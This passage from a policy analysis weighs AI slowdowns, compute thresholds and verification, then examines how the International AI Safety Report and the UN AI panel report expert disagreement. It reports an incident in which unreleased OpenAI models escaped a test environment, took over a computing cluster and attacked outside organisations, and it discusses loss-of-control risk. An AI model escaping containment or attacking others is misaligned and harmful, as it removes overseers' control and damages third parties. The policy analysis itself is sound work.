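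In June, Anthropic argued against one laboratory pausing alone, because that would mainly change who leads (Quartz, 2026). It said a credible slowdown would need several leading laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions and verify that the others had stopped. It also warned that a slowdown could leave "everyone less safe" if it let the least cautious developers catch up (quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation). In that case the 5% would be negative. The Institute for Progress estimates that the United States leads China by about eight months, and a long national halt could use up that lead.

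Checking compliance would be hard. The institute describes using power meters to infer what kind of work a data centre is doing, and rerunning a small sample of its calculations as a spot check. None of this technology is mature, and by optimistic counts barely 50 people work on it. A government that wanted a reliable agreement today would probably need large-scale inspections or data-centre shutdowns.

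Rivals may also refuse to slow down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reports that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". However, Amodei credits the White House with setting up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline is much less than a slowdown, but the two governments could use it to share the warnings that a threshold rule would need.

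The size of the assumed loss also matters here. At a loss of $20,000bn, a halt in one country is worthwhile only if the chance of disaster after a take-off is above 30%. With the loss from human extinction used in the compute-threshold case, that switching point falls to about 0.2%. Even the lowest forecast that Soares mentions is well above 0.2%, so the argument would depend on whether a national halt reduces the risk at all.

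### Would the extra time reduce the risk?

Even if every country complied, a slowdown after a take-off would have to remove at least 15% of the risk to be worth $300bn. Experts dispute whether it would, and the answer determines whether to slow down at the threshold or to prepare without ever slowing.

Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how advanced AI goes wrong. He thinks researchers can learn this from today's models, and that an extra year or two spent on making AI behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. AI can also speed up that research. In one Anthropic experiment on an open safety problem, its models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers given similar time improved it by 23%. A single experiment run by the company that sells the models is weak evidence,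 but if the result is typical, a month of safety work now achieves more than it did in 2023.

Soares doubts that ordinary security measures would achieve anything once AI systems are improving themselves. He is far more worried than most of the signatories but, like the pessimist who opposed the testing rule, he expects less from some of what they would do with the time gained by slowing down.

The cost of slowing depends on what companies do instead. In August, Fist and Khan of the Institute for Progress proposed that companies that cross a threshold move staff and computing power from the riskiest research to safety research, defences such as fixing software flaws, and spreading existing AI more widely. If that cut the cost to $100bn, a slowdown would need to remove only 5% of the risk to be worthwhile.

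### What would regulation or a backlash cost?

Fist, Khan and colleagues write in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they "aren't certain" the benefits of slowing AI development outweigh its downsides, especially since governments might regulate badly. But they also fear that, without preparation, a visible AI disaster could lead voters to demand something cruder, such as a ban on data centres. In a recent Gallup poll, a supermajority of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area. Fourteen states were considering moratoriums.

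This dispute can change the choice between carrying on and preparing. Suppose a harmful law would cost $1,000bn. If preparing makes such a law 2 percentage points more likely, because officials misuse the new powers, the expected cost of preparing rises by $20bn. The threshold rule is then better than carrying on only if q is above about 17%, up from 3%. If preparing makes the law 2 points less likely, it saves an expected $20bn and is worthwhile even if a take-off is impossible.

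The people asking for a slowdown also have commercial interests. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and asks whether the industry should police itself. Amodei has asked the US government for an exemption from antitrust law so that competitors can coordinate on safety. An official could reasonably want the government, rather than the companies, to set any limits, because companies that agreed on a pace among themselves might also use the agreement to protect their lead. OpenAI also argued in June that democratic governments, "not private companies acting alone", must determine the rules (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

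### When OpenAI stopped its own training

In July 2026 several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside organisations, including Hugging Face. Altman said the breach forced OpenAI to pause its model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

A leading company can stop training without waiting for a law or for its rivals. Before July, someone could have argued that competition made any pause impossible. A pause by one company also avoids the problem Felstead (2026) raises, that antitrust law might prevent laboratories from agreeing to stop together.

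OpenAI's pause is much weaker evidence for the options a government is considering. OpenAI paused after an attack, when it had an urgent problem to fix, whereas a threshold rule would require companies to slow down before anything had gone wrong. The pause also didn't require a rival to do the same, or an outsider to confirm what OpenAI's computers were doing. Anthropic's promise to give outside evaluators employee-like access is more useful for verification, because it would let someone else check the next pause.

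It also gives a government little evidence about what a long slowdown would cost. In a June comment on release delays, Willison (2026) wrote that developers earn back much of a model's training cost in the few months after its release, before competitors catch up. A company that can afford a short interruption might resist a year-long one.

### Measures for people who disagree

Since these disputes may take years to settle, the Institute for Progress looked for measures that a government would be unlikely to regret. It set five criteria. A measure should:

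1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if the feared risks prove unlikely
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage
5. avoid creating a regulator that somebody is likely to misuse.

The institute's 23 recommendations fall into seven areas. The last two columns of the table test them against two opposed views of the future.

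| Area | Number | Example | If AI research never takes off | If it takes off soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 2 | Incident reports on models used inside companies | Still useful for ordinary incidents | Gives earlier warning |
| Government expertise | 3 | At least $84m a year for the US government's AI testing centre | Still useful for testing models | Useful, but probably too small |
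| Risk strategy | 1 | Guidelines that set thresholds in advance | Little lost unless officials misuse them | Necessary for a threshold rule |
| Verification | 6 | A pilot data centre whose work others can check | Largely wasted | Makes an agreement enforceable |
| Resilience | 2 | $80m a year for early detection of new pathogens | Useful against natural outbreaks | Useful if ready in time |
| The US lead | 7 | Tighter controls on chip exports | Good for those who value the lead | Buys time or speeds up the race |
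| International cooperation | 2 | Shared guidelines with China | Little lost | Necessary for an agreement |

The resilience measures pass most easily, since a country that can detect new diseases early benefits whatever happens with AI. Verification meets the third criterion mainly because it costs little compared with a slowdown. Its regret, in the earlier section's sense, is low, although a sceptic would get little for the money.

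The case for the measures to extend the US lead depends much more on the official's views. Chip controls deliberately slow the spread of AI to China, which is hard to reconcile with the second criterion. They meet the fourth only if American developers are more cautious, and Chinese officials would presumably dispute that. More electricity and data centres would help the economy, but would also give companies more computing power for the research that worries the letter's signatories.

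### Preparation is not neutral

A reader of Fist and Khan's article objected that extending the American lead seems to contradict the aim of moving away from ever more powerful models. The institute's answer in its report is that a longer lead would let American companies move computing power from automated research to safety without falling behind. But none of the 23 measures requires them to do so. A president who sees AI as a race could accept the chip controls and the data centres without ever slowing AI development.

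Verification also raises the opposite worry, because governments are more likely to make an agreement they can check. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who signed the letter, counts this in the plan's favour. He writes in *Import AI 468* (2026) that the measures would give countries "more moves they can make". Someone who expects governments to slow AI for bad reasons would see those extra moves as a drawback. Pethokoukis (2026), who favours continued progress, doubts in *FP! Week In Review #43* that governments will do much to delay AI, partly because of political polarisation and competition with China. If he is right, verification is more likely to waste money than to be a threat.

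An official therefore shouldn't treat the 23 measures as one package. Both views in the table support disease detection, incident reports and a better-funded testing centre, so the government could adopt those while the arguments continue. Chip controls and verification need a separate decision, because their value depends on whether a future government would, and should, use them to slow AI development.

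## Checking how international AI assessments report disagreement now

A government choosing a compute threshold or considering a slowdown can consult two international assessments of the evidence on AI. Both are required to report where experts disagree, but they seldom show which disagreements could change the government's choice. Including this would save the government a lot of work.

### The two bodies

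World leaders asked for the first assessment, which became the *International AI Safety Report*, at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. More than 30 people wrote the second edition, published in February 2026, and more than 100 experts contributed. Nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations commented on the draft, as did senior researchers, civil society groups and companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers had full discretion over the content, and Bengio had ultimate responsibility for it. The report makes no specific policy recommendations.

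The rules on disagreement come from the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). Writers must state where experts agree and "acknowledge where and why there is disagreement". If the countries' nominees could not settle a point, the chair decided, and a nominee who still objected could have that noted in a footnote or an appendix. The procedure for objections covered only the first report's two versions. The first full edition followed the agreed rules, according to the UK government (2025). The second edition's account of its process mentions only that the writers incorporated reviewers' feedback "where appropriate".

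The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in 2025 and appointed its 40 members to three-year terms in February 2026. They come from all five UN regions and serve as individuals. The panel's mandate is to document scientific consensus and disagreements without prescribing policy, and it excludes military uses of AI. The members wrote their preliminary report in three months, meeting once in person for three days and more than 60 times online. No member has to endorse every point. The panel plans to consult outside experts more widely, and its next annual report will inform a UN meeting on AI governance in New York in May 2027, according to the panel's website.

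The two bodies are not independent, so a government that finds the same warning in both texts shouldn't count it twice. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, with the journalist Maria Ressa. Two panel members, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers on the second edition, and the panel cites that edition several times, including for the evidence dilemma.

### Four questions about five subjects

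To use a report of a dispute, a minister needs to know what the experts disagree about, who holds which view, why they disagree and which policy choice depends on the answer. The table applies these four questions to each assessment's reporting on five subjects.

In the "Who" column, "partly" means the authors cite work on different sides but mostly identify the people only as "some experts" or "others". In the "Choice" column, it means they name a choice but don't explain how settling the dispute would change it.

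| Subject | Assessment | Dispute stated? | Who? | Why? | Choice? | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological risk | Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | "Substantial uncertainty remains" |
| Biological risk | UN panel | No | No | No | No | "remain poorly understood" |
| Cyberattacks | Bengio and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | "uncertainty about whether AI benefits attackers or defenders more" |
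| Cyberattacks | UN panel | No | No | No | Partly | "can be used both by attackers and defenders" |
| Loss of control | Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | "Expert opinion on the likelihood of loss of control varies greatly" |
| Loss of control | UN panel | No | No | No | No | "the risk of losing control of one or more AI agents grows significantly" |
| Jobs | Bengio and colleagues | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | "Economists disagree on the magnitude of future impacts" |
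| Jobs | UN panel | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | "the debate is about how labour markets absorb AI" |
| Open-weight models | Bengio and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | "this depends on relevant decision-makers' risk tolerance" |
| Open-weight models | UN panel | No | No | No | Partly | "different trade-offs for access, transparency, reproducibility, security and control" |

Another reader might move a few of these marks up or down a step. The overall difference would remain, because the UN panel states a clear dispute on only one of the five subjects. On the others it describes dangers, trade-offs or gaps in the evidence.

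The two texts differ most on loss of control. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find even human extinction plausible, while others think such outcomes implausible. Bengio and colleagues attribute this disagreement to different expectations about what AI systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will deploy them. The UN panel warns that the risk is growing and that current oversight cannot manage it, but doesn't mention that any expert doubts this. Bengio leads both bodies, so the panel must have known about the dispute.

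Even in the fuller account, Bengio and colleagues group together two kinds of sceptic that a minister would need to distinguish: those who think AI will never have the necessary abilities, and those who think monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The first group has no reason to pay for monitoring to prevent loss of control, but the second may well support a rule requiring it, because their confidence depends on somebody doing the monitoring.

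On biological risk, Bengio and colleagues report a debate about whether AI mainly helps people who already have expertise or also enables novices. They explain that the law makes direct experiments difficult, so researchers often test AI on similar but harmless tasks. They also discuss whether to restrict open biological AI tools or support their development, and cite a survey of 375 such tools in which only 3% had any safeguards. But they don't connect the debate to this choice. A government worried about novices might concentrate on chatbots, while one worried about trained biologists might look first at the specialised tools. The UN panel gives the subject little more than a sentence in its list of evidence gaps.

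On cyberattacks, both bodies explain that AI can help attackers as well as defenders. Bengio and colleagues add that the balance depends partly on decisions about access to models, research funding and standards. An official would therefore have to ask experts who would benefit more under each policy, since asking only who will benefit more is too vague. Both texts are also dated. Bengio and colleagues used evidence from before December 2025 and knew of no real attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. The UN panel published on 1 July 2026, the month in which OpenAI's unreleased models attacked Hugging Face.

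The UN panel reports disagreement best on jobs. The forecasts it cites range from AI adding less than 1% to productivity over ten years to a scenario of full automation, in which output rises tenfold while real wages fall sharply. It also cites a large survey of forecasts, which found that most of the disagreement about economic effects remains even when experts assume the same pace of AI progress. A government with money for one study would therefore probably learn more from research on how firms and workers adapt than from another forecast of AI's abilities.

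The two assessments also interpret the early evidence on jobs differently, though neither report mentions this. The UN panel contrasts near-zero effects in Denmark with a relative fall in employment of roughly 15% among American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI, and treats the contrast as evidence that national institutions matter. Bengio and colleagues cite national studies from both countries that found no effect on overall employment, and separate studies that found declines among young workers. So the contrast may come partly from comparing young workers with the whole workforce. A government might copy Denmark's institutions if they explain the contrast, but help for people starting their careers would make more sense if the difference is due to age.

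Bengio and colleagues begin their discussion of open-weight models with the choice between stricter requirements and exemptions. They explain that for models too weak to be dangerous, the benefits may outweigh the added risk, depending on how much risk the decision-maker will accept. They don't report who favours which policy. They also write that developers "should not release models without evaluating risks", which is close to a recommendation, though one for companies. The UN panel compares four degrees of openness by how much control outsiders gain and how well the developer can prevent misuse. That comparison would help a minister list her options, but she wouldn't learn from it that experts disagree about them.

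The second edition's best account of a dispute concerns a different subject, how quickly people will adopt AI. Some researchers point to its rapid uptake in particular sectors, while others argue that organisations and regulators need years to adapt however fast the technology moves. Bengio and colleagues explain that this affects the timing of policy, because rules designed for rapid adoption may be premature and rules that assume slow adoption may be too weak. This passage comes close to answering all four questions, but it doesn't give a switching point, such as the rate of adoption at which a government should act.

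### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Bengio's team published an interim version, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, in May 2024, before a second summit in Seoul. His foreword drew attention to both consensus and disagreement about the capabilities and risks of advanced AI. The UK government described the report's approach as "deliberately inclusive of different views". Press coverage focused mainly on the disagreement. Computer Weekly's *Report highlights disagreement among experts on AI safety* described differing opinions on the likelihood of mass unemployment, AI-enabled terrorism and loss of control.

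The first full edition followed in January 2025. Its contributors wrote that they "continue to disagree on several questions, minor and major", a line quoted in Global Relay's *First international AI safety report says our choices and judgment are key*. The milder equivalent in the 2026 edition is that contributors "differ on some points".

The 2026 edition is more useful in other ways. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI, dropping subjects such as bias, privacy and copyright. They ended each section by describing gaps in the evidence and challenges for policymakers. They also added forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute and scenarios from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries.

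The OECD describes four paths for AI to 2030, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. If progress stalls, AI systems still need a lot of human help with anything long or complex. If it accelerates, they match or surpass people at cognitive work. The OECD considers all four paths plausible but doesn't give their probabilities. A government could still use them to look for a policy that works acceptably in all four. Bengio and colleagues call planning for several scenarios "essential" but don't look for such a policy.

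The forecasts show more precisely who disagrees. In a pilot study, forecasters estimated the chance that, within the next few years, AI would progress as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The median was 20% among specialists in forecasting AI and 8% among superforecasters. The superforecasters' median rose to 18% on the assumption that AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects. This condition therefore accounts for most of the gap, and people can watch for it.

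An official can also check whether the difference between these numbers would change a policy choice. In the illustrative slowdown example, a rule that takes effect at a threshold was the best option if the chance of a take-off was between about 3% and 67%. The pilot study's event isn't quite the same as a take-off, but if it is close enough, both groups would recommend the threshold rule, and the government could adopt it without resolving their disagreement.

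Forecasts go out of date quickly, however. Bengio and colleagues reported that experts gave AI an even chance of scoring 75% by 2030 on the undergraduate-level problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test. By the time the UN panel published, the best score on the test's first three tiers, which include harder problems, was already 88%. Still, readers can tell when a forecast with a number and a date was wrong, which they can't do with a statement like "some experts expect rapid progress."

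### Criticism of the UN panel

Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects to the panel's definition of AI. In 2019 the OECD defined AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives", but it dropped that phrase in 2023. The UN panel describes systems that "perceive, learn and act", and its definition mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio argues that this hides developers' responsibility and that governments will copy the omission into their policies. The wording could also affect which options a government lists, because officials may think first of tests and containment if they picture AI as something that acts by itself, and of liability and design rules if they picture it as a company's product.

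The panel's text partly addresses this complaint. Salvaggio quotes its statement that the main causes of harm are "design and deployment decisions". Elsewhere the panel describes AI's power to persuade as "engineered, not inevitable" and says that private firms make many of the decisions about safeguards and release. Salvaggio's complaint therefore applies more to the definition than to the findings, but other bodies are more likely to borrow the definition.

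Tony Oweke represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, he writes that governments have to see the panel as legitimate, but that it loses credibility if they influence its findings. Developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel, and richer countries strongly opposed that. Oweke also doubts that the panel can stay independent of the industry, because four of its 40 members work mainly for big American technology companies. The panel's report, published three weeks later, states that every member has promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. Members who work for these companies still have an interest in their employers' success, even if they take no orders from them.

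Oweke's other criticism, which has more to do with how the panel reports disagreement, is that the resolution that created it doesn't specify how it should set its rules of procedure. The UN's climate and biodiversity panels each have an assembly of member states that decides such rules, including how to prepare and approve reports. These procedures are slow. A climate assessment takes six or seven years, while the AI panel has to report annually.

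The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) suggested a different design for the panel, with notes of dissenting opinions and a two-thirds vote on the final text if consensus failed. The July report contains no notes of dissent and doesn't explain how a member could add one. A government reading it can't tell whether any of the 40 members think loss of control is unlikely.

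## Deciding whether a report should lead with decisive disputes or list every view

An international assessment can list every expert view on AI risk and analyze which disputes would change a government's choice, but its first few pages don't have room for both. Many officials will read only those pages, so the writers have to decide which to put first.

### The case for leading with decisive disputes

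Baruch Fischhoff, a decision scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that experts should concentrate on the uncertainties that matter to their readers' decisions. In 2014 he and Alex Davis published a procedure for this, summarised in Carnegie Mellon University's *The Science of Science Communication* (2014). Scientists identify the facts that matter to the decision, work out how uncertain they are and why, draft a message, and test whether it succeeds. Fischhoff and Davis warn that scientists may otherwise overemphasise unimportant uncertainties and leave out others because of the habits of their field.

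*Fostering trustworthy information* (2025) notes that people who use research struggle to tell which uncertainties are academic details and which affect policy. Assessment writers are better placed to make that distinction, because they have spent months with the evidence, while a minister's adviser may have only an afternoon.

An unsorted list can also make a government wait for no good reason. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes an experiment in which Amos Tversky and Eldar Shafir asked students whether they would buy a holiday after a difficult exam. Most of those who imagined they had passed said yes, as did most of those who imagined they had failed. Students who imagined they didn't yet know the result were much less likely to buy, and many would have paid a small sum to put off the decision until they knew, even though the result would not have changed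 the choice for most of them.

The holiday was hypothetical, and the review found no systematic research on how people act when they learn that a fact is uncertain. But a minister who reads that experts put the baseline risk at 12% and 20% could easily react the same way and ask for another study, even though both estimates favour the testing rule. She has less reason to wait if the writers tell her that the dispute wouldn't change her choice.

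Leading with decisive disputes also helps research funders choose what to fund. In the running example, settling one dispute about the baseline risk was worth about eighteen times as much as settling another. A report that gave each dispute a paragraph would give a funder no reason to prefer the first.

Asking what a decision depends on can also expose a dispute that agreed wording hides. In 1951 an American intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, a founder of modern intelligence analysis, asked the colleagues who had approved that phrase what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, as Fischhoff recounts in *Communicating Uncertainty*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. If the president would have sent reinforcements at 50%, this dispute was decisive, but the estimate's wording hid it from him.

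### The case for listing every view

Whether a dispute is decisive depends on the government and its options. A country with no frontier developers gains little from knowing where to set a compute threshold, but it may care a lot about whether it can rely on foreign open-weight models. Different forecasting disputes can also matter to governments that have the same options but different values, as with the two officials who disagreed about counting losses abroad. An assessment for all UN members has to serve all of these governments.

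Policy options also change after a report is published. Within a month of the UN panel's report, restricting open weights and slowing AI development had both become serious policy questions in Washington. If the report had listed only decisive disputes, it could have left out the ones that bear on those questions.

Fischhoff and Davis's own work gives another reason to keep the full range of views. They distinguish people who need a signal telling them whether to act, such as whether to evacuate before a hurricane, from people choosing among fixed options and people still learning how something works so that they can create options. A short list of disputes tied to existing options is little use to a government that is still looking for a policy, because it needs to know how experts think the danger arises.

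The most serious worry is that the view left off the first page turns out to be right. In its 2007 summary for policymakers, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) projected that the sea would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. That range excluded possible much faster ice loss from Greenland and West Antarctica, which the models could not represent. The West Antarctic sheet alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about 5 metres. *The Limits of Consensus* (Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues, 2007) argued that the emphasis on consensus had fixed policymakers' attention on the expected outcomes when they also needed to understand the extreme ones. The IPCC's full chapters explained the limitations, but according to the extracts in Grist, the caveats in the summaries were often cryptic or missing.

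Oppenheimer and colleagues compare this with the ozone layer. From 1974, scientists projected ozone loss using models that left out certain chemical reactions because most researchers had discounted them. Those reactions turned out to explain the ozone hole reported in 1985. Not everyone accepted the comparison with sea level. A January 2008 reply, excerpted in India Environment Portal's *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused Oppenheimer and colleagues of "several misleading statements", including the suggestion that a premature drive for consensus had led the IPCC to understate the risk.

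Even if Oppenheimer and colleagues are right, their examples count against summaries of consensus more than against lists of decisive disputes. A planner choosing between sea defences built for 60 cm and for a metre of sea-level rise needed to know about the ice sheets more than almost anything else in the summary. A search for decisive disputes would have found this, but only if it had included the scientists whose concerns the models left out. The highest or lowest estimate is often the only one that would change the decision. So the writers have to collect every view before they can tell which disputes are decisive, even if the report then leads with those.

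Andy Stirling, who studies science policy at the University of Sussex, wants advice to be "plural and conditional". In *Keep it complex* (2010), he describes 63 studies of the health and environmental costs of energy technologies. Many gave very narrow uncertainty ranges or none, yet results across the studies differed by orders of magnitude and could together justify almost any ranking of the technologies. Plural advice sets out the reasonable interpretations even-handedly, and conditional advice also explains the assumptions, values and intentions behind each one. So Stirling would object both to a short list that dropped reasonable views and to a full list that didn't explain them in this way.

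### Does naming a decisive dispute prescribe a policy?

Both international assessments have to inform governments without telling them what to do. A critic could reasonably argue that a list of decisive disputes breaks that rule.

The writers have to choose which options to compare, and that choice can favour a policy. The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider called the definition of the alternatives "the supreme instrument of power". A minister who wants testing, for example, can get advice in favour of it by leaving a reporting rule off the list of options.

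The comparison also depends on values, even when it is phrased as a fact. The claim that the testing rule does better than doing nothing if p is above 8% is true only for someone who counts losses abroad and gives a dollar lost in a disaster the same weight as any other dollar.

A conditional statement can work as a recommendation. If page 1 has a conditional statement about p and page 40 has a survey in which most experts put p at 12%, readers will draw the conclusion themselves. Writers who wanted to push a policy could even choose a condition that nobody disputes. For example, "If AI models sometimes behave unexpectedly, testing is better than doing nothing" effectively recommends testing.

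A sentence like "if X, option A does better than option B" can still prescribe a policy, as the last example shows, even though it leaves readers to decide whether X is true. To avoid this, the condition has to be one that informed experts really dispute, and the sentence has to state the standard by which A does better. An opponent of the testing rule can accept that "if p is above 8%, the testing rule prevents more damage than it costs, counting losses in every country equally." She might still think that the government has no right to restrict developers on such evidence, or that $20bn would do more good in hospitals. If the writers add that the switching point is 20% for someone who counts only losses at home, readers can see that the choice of standard is theirs.

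If research later settled the dispute and everyone accepted that p was 12%, the sentence would imply that the rule pays for itself by that standard. But any relevant evidence has policy implications for people who already know what they want. A trial showing that a drug doesn't work gives a health service a strong reason to stop buying it, but people don't accuse the researchers of setting health policy.

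The critic also assumes that a report without options is neutral. In *Cartography of pathways*, Edenhofer and Kowarsch (2015) argue instead that value judgements enter when researchers frame a problem, and that words such as "risk" and "efficiency" already carry them. If so, writers who leave out the options still influence the choice, but readers find it harder to see how.

Edenhofer and Kowarsch suggest that experts should act as mapmakers and politicians as navigators. The experts and the people affected by a problem define it together. The experts then work out the consequences of several policies, including side effects, and politicians choose among them after a public debate. Once a policy is in force, the experts check what it did.

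Mapping a policy's consequences may give people a reason to change their goals as well as their methods. In Edenhofer and Kowarsch's example, a government wants to keep global warming below 2°C as cheaply as possible and relies heavily on bioenergy. Growing the crops could raise food prices, and the change in land use could increase greenhouse gas emissions. The government would have to add food security to its goals and might reconsider the 2°C target.

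The IPCC's working group on reducing emissions, which Edenhofer co-chaired, has partly followed this model. Its 2014 report explored the consequences of several levels of ambition instead of recommending one. This precedent is useful because the IPCC works with governments much more closely than the AI assessments do. Edenhofer and Kowarsch admit that the mapping takes immense effort, that some governments strongly resist any evaluation of their policies, and that researchers know little about what existing climate policies have achieved. The last problem is at least as bad for AI, where the UN panel found that people rarely measure the effects of governance.

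An AI assessment could therefore seldom give the exact point at which a policy decision would change, but it could often show which policy an answer to a disputed question would favour. For example, if chatbots help novices make biological weapons more than specialised tools help trained biologists, safeguards on chatbots protect more people than safeguards on the tools, assuming both work equally well. A government could use that comparison without a numerical estimate of the risk.

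The critic's point about who picks the options remains. Edenhofer and Kowarsch want assessments to involve policymakers and other affected people, and to include paths that reflect opposing political goals. The climate and biodiversity panels already divide the work in a way that would suit this. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, governments help define the questions, while experts are responsible for assessing the evidence. An AI panel could ask every government to submit options and publish all of them. The richer countries that opposed any government influence over the UN panel might object even to that, but a public list is much easier to criticise than options the writers had in mind and never stated.

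### What happened to the dissents on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave Congress a National Intelligence Estimate, their most formal kind of assessment, on Iraq's weapons. Congress was about to vote on going to war. The agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and they recorded dissents. Experts at the Department of Energy thought some aluminium tubes Iraq had bought were more likely to be for rocket launchers than for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau saw no "compelling case" that Iraq had a comprehensive nuclear weapons programme. *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* refers readers to the State Department's view in the first paragraph of its declassified key judgements.

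*U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, by Brooks Jackson of FactCheck.org, cites a Washington Post report that at most six senators and only a few House members read past the summary, which took up five of the document's 92 pages. But in a later survey, 22 senators claimed to have read it all.

The public saw only an unclassified version, which the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) released one week before the vote, as the Carnegie Endowment (2004) describes. A Senate committee found that this version left out key dissents, overstated what the agencies knew about Iraq's stockpiles, and in one case added threatening language, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Key Revisions Were Made to CIA Document*.

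A presidential commission later criticised the wording too, pointing out that "most agencies believe" can hide the fact that the dissenting agency knows more than the majority. The Department of Energy's experts, for example, were better placed than most to judge uranium enrichment. A list that only counts how many experts hold each view has the same fault, so readers also need to know who dissents, on what grounds, and with what expertise.

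Even so, better presentation might not have changed the vote. Jackson notes that even the State Department's sceptics saw evidence of "at least a limited effort" on nuclear weapons. The agencies also broadly agreed, wrongly, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons. The dispute about the tubes was not decisive for a senator who would have voted for war because of those weapons alone. Changing how a report presents disagreements also cannot reveal a mistake that nobody disputes.

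The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) set analytic standards after the war, in 2007, and revised them in 2015, according to ODNI's *Objectivity*. ODNI now requires analysts to explain the uncertainty behind their major judgements and to analyse alternatives. The Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Estimates* adds that estimates now include a box explaining terms such as "we judge" and the levels of confidence.

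An estimate on Iran in late 2007 shows what those changes left out. In the published summary, the agencies judged "with high confidence" that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. The diplomat Dennis Ross objected that designing a weapon was the easier part and producing the nuclear material was the real issue. Iran was still enriching uranium. If Ross was right, the agencies had stated their confidence on a question that the policy did not depend on.

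This is partly because these estimates seldom cover American options in detail. The Congressional Research Service gives an earlier example. In late 1990, intelligence agencies predicted that a war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait would last at least six months and cause many casualties. Several senators voted against the war largely because of that prediction, but the ground fighting ended in days. A former Senate Intelligence Committee staff member complained that the committee had never received an assessment of American forces, including stealth aircraft. In terms of the testing example, the senators had an estimate of the danger but not of how well the measure would work.

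Recording dissent also draws social disapproval. An opinion article in the Los Angeles Times (2005) describes how agencies that disagree "take" a footnote, and compares footnotes to "unpleasant noises at a banquet". People will use a right to dissent more freely if dissent is an expected part of the format.

### Interest rates, genetically modified crops and medical guidelines

The Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, publishes its members' differing recommendations and the reasons for them. Stirling asks why scientific advice doesn't normally work this way. One answer is that the committee has a much simpler job. It chooses between raising, lowering and holding a single rate, makes the decision itself, and can soon revise it.

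A 2003 British review of the science of genetically modified crops is a closer match. The panel set out its uncertainties and differing views, and its findings gave the technology "neither a red nor a green light". Stirling, a panel member, thinks this helped supporters and critics work together because neither side had to win. But the minutes recorded covert attempts to damage his career, and by 2010 Britain had not repeated the approach.

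In an earlier study, a researcher mapped how leading advisers' rankings of crop policies depended on their assumptions. Civil servants told him the results would be "absolutely no use" in this form, but when he presented them to the responsible minister, Mo Mowlam, she immediately saw the value of having the alternatives laid out. This is one minister's reaction, reported by the researcher whose work she liked, but it is a reason to test report formats on ministers themselves.

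Many medical guideline panels use a system called GRADE to link evidence to decisions. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) cites GRADE as an example of a mature way to judge evidence. A panel rates the certainty of the evidence from very low to high, then considers benefits, harms, costs and patients' values before making a strong or conditional recommendation. A conditional recommendation is for cases where well-informed patients could reasonably make different choices.

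GRADE panels can also rate how certain they are that an effect lies on one side of a threshold. Assessors of AI risk could do the same with switching points. At a baseline risk of 40%, where the testing rule has to remove only 5% of the risk to be worth adopting, experts might be almost certain that it removes more than that, yet have no idea how much more. A report that described their evidence only as "very uncertain" would mislead the minister.

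Guideline panels finish by recommending a treatment. The AI assessments can't make recommendations, but their writers could still complete the earlier steps.

### A format that does both

The writers could start with an annex that lists every view, who holds it, and their reasons and evidence. From this they would draw up a table of decisive disputes, at most two pages long, to go at the front of the report. Disputes that wouldn't change any of the submitted choices would stay in the annex, each with a sentence explaining why. That sentence would help an official answer anyone who uses the dispute as a reason to wait.

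A single set of options wouldn't suit every reader, so the front table could have one part for governments that can regulate frontier developers and another for those that mostly import AI. The writers should publish their criteria for inclusion before they see any estimates. For example, a dispute might qualify if experts who meet a stated standard fall on both sides of a switching point, and if a wrong choice would cause more than a stated amount of loss. The writers should also publish the disputes they rejected.

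Any writer should be able to add a short signed dissent beside an entry, and anyone who shortens the report should have to keep the note. A few writers together should be able to add a dispute that the others left out. The IPCC already allows something similar. According to Bommasani, when its authors can't agree, they may describe alternative interpretations and attach dissenting comments.

The table below is a sample entry for a dispute from the open-weight case. The estimates of the gap come from Britain's AI Security Institute, but the six months that defenders need and the note of dissent are illustrative.

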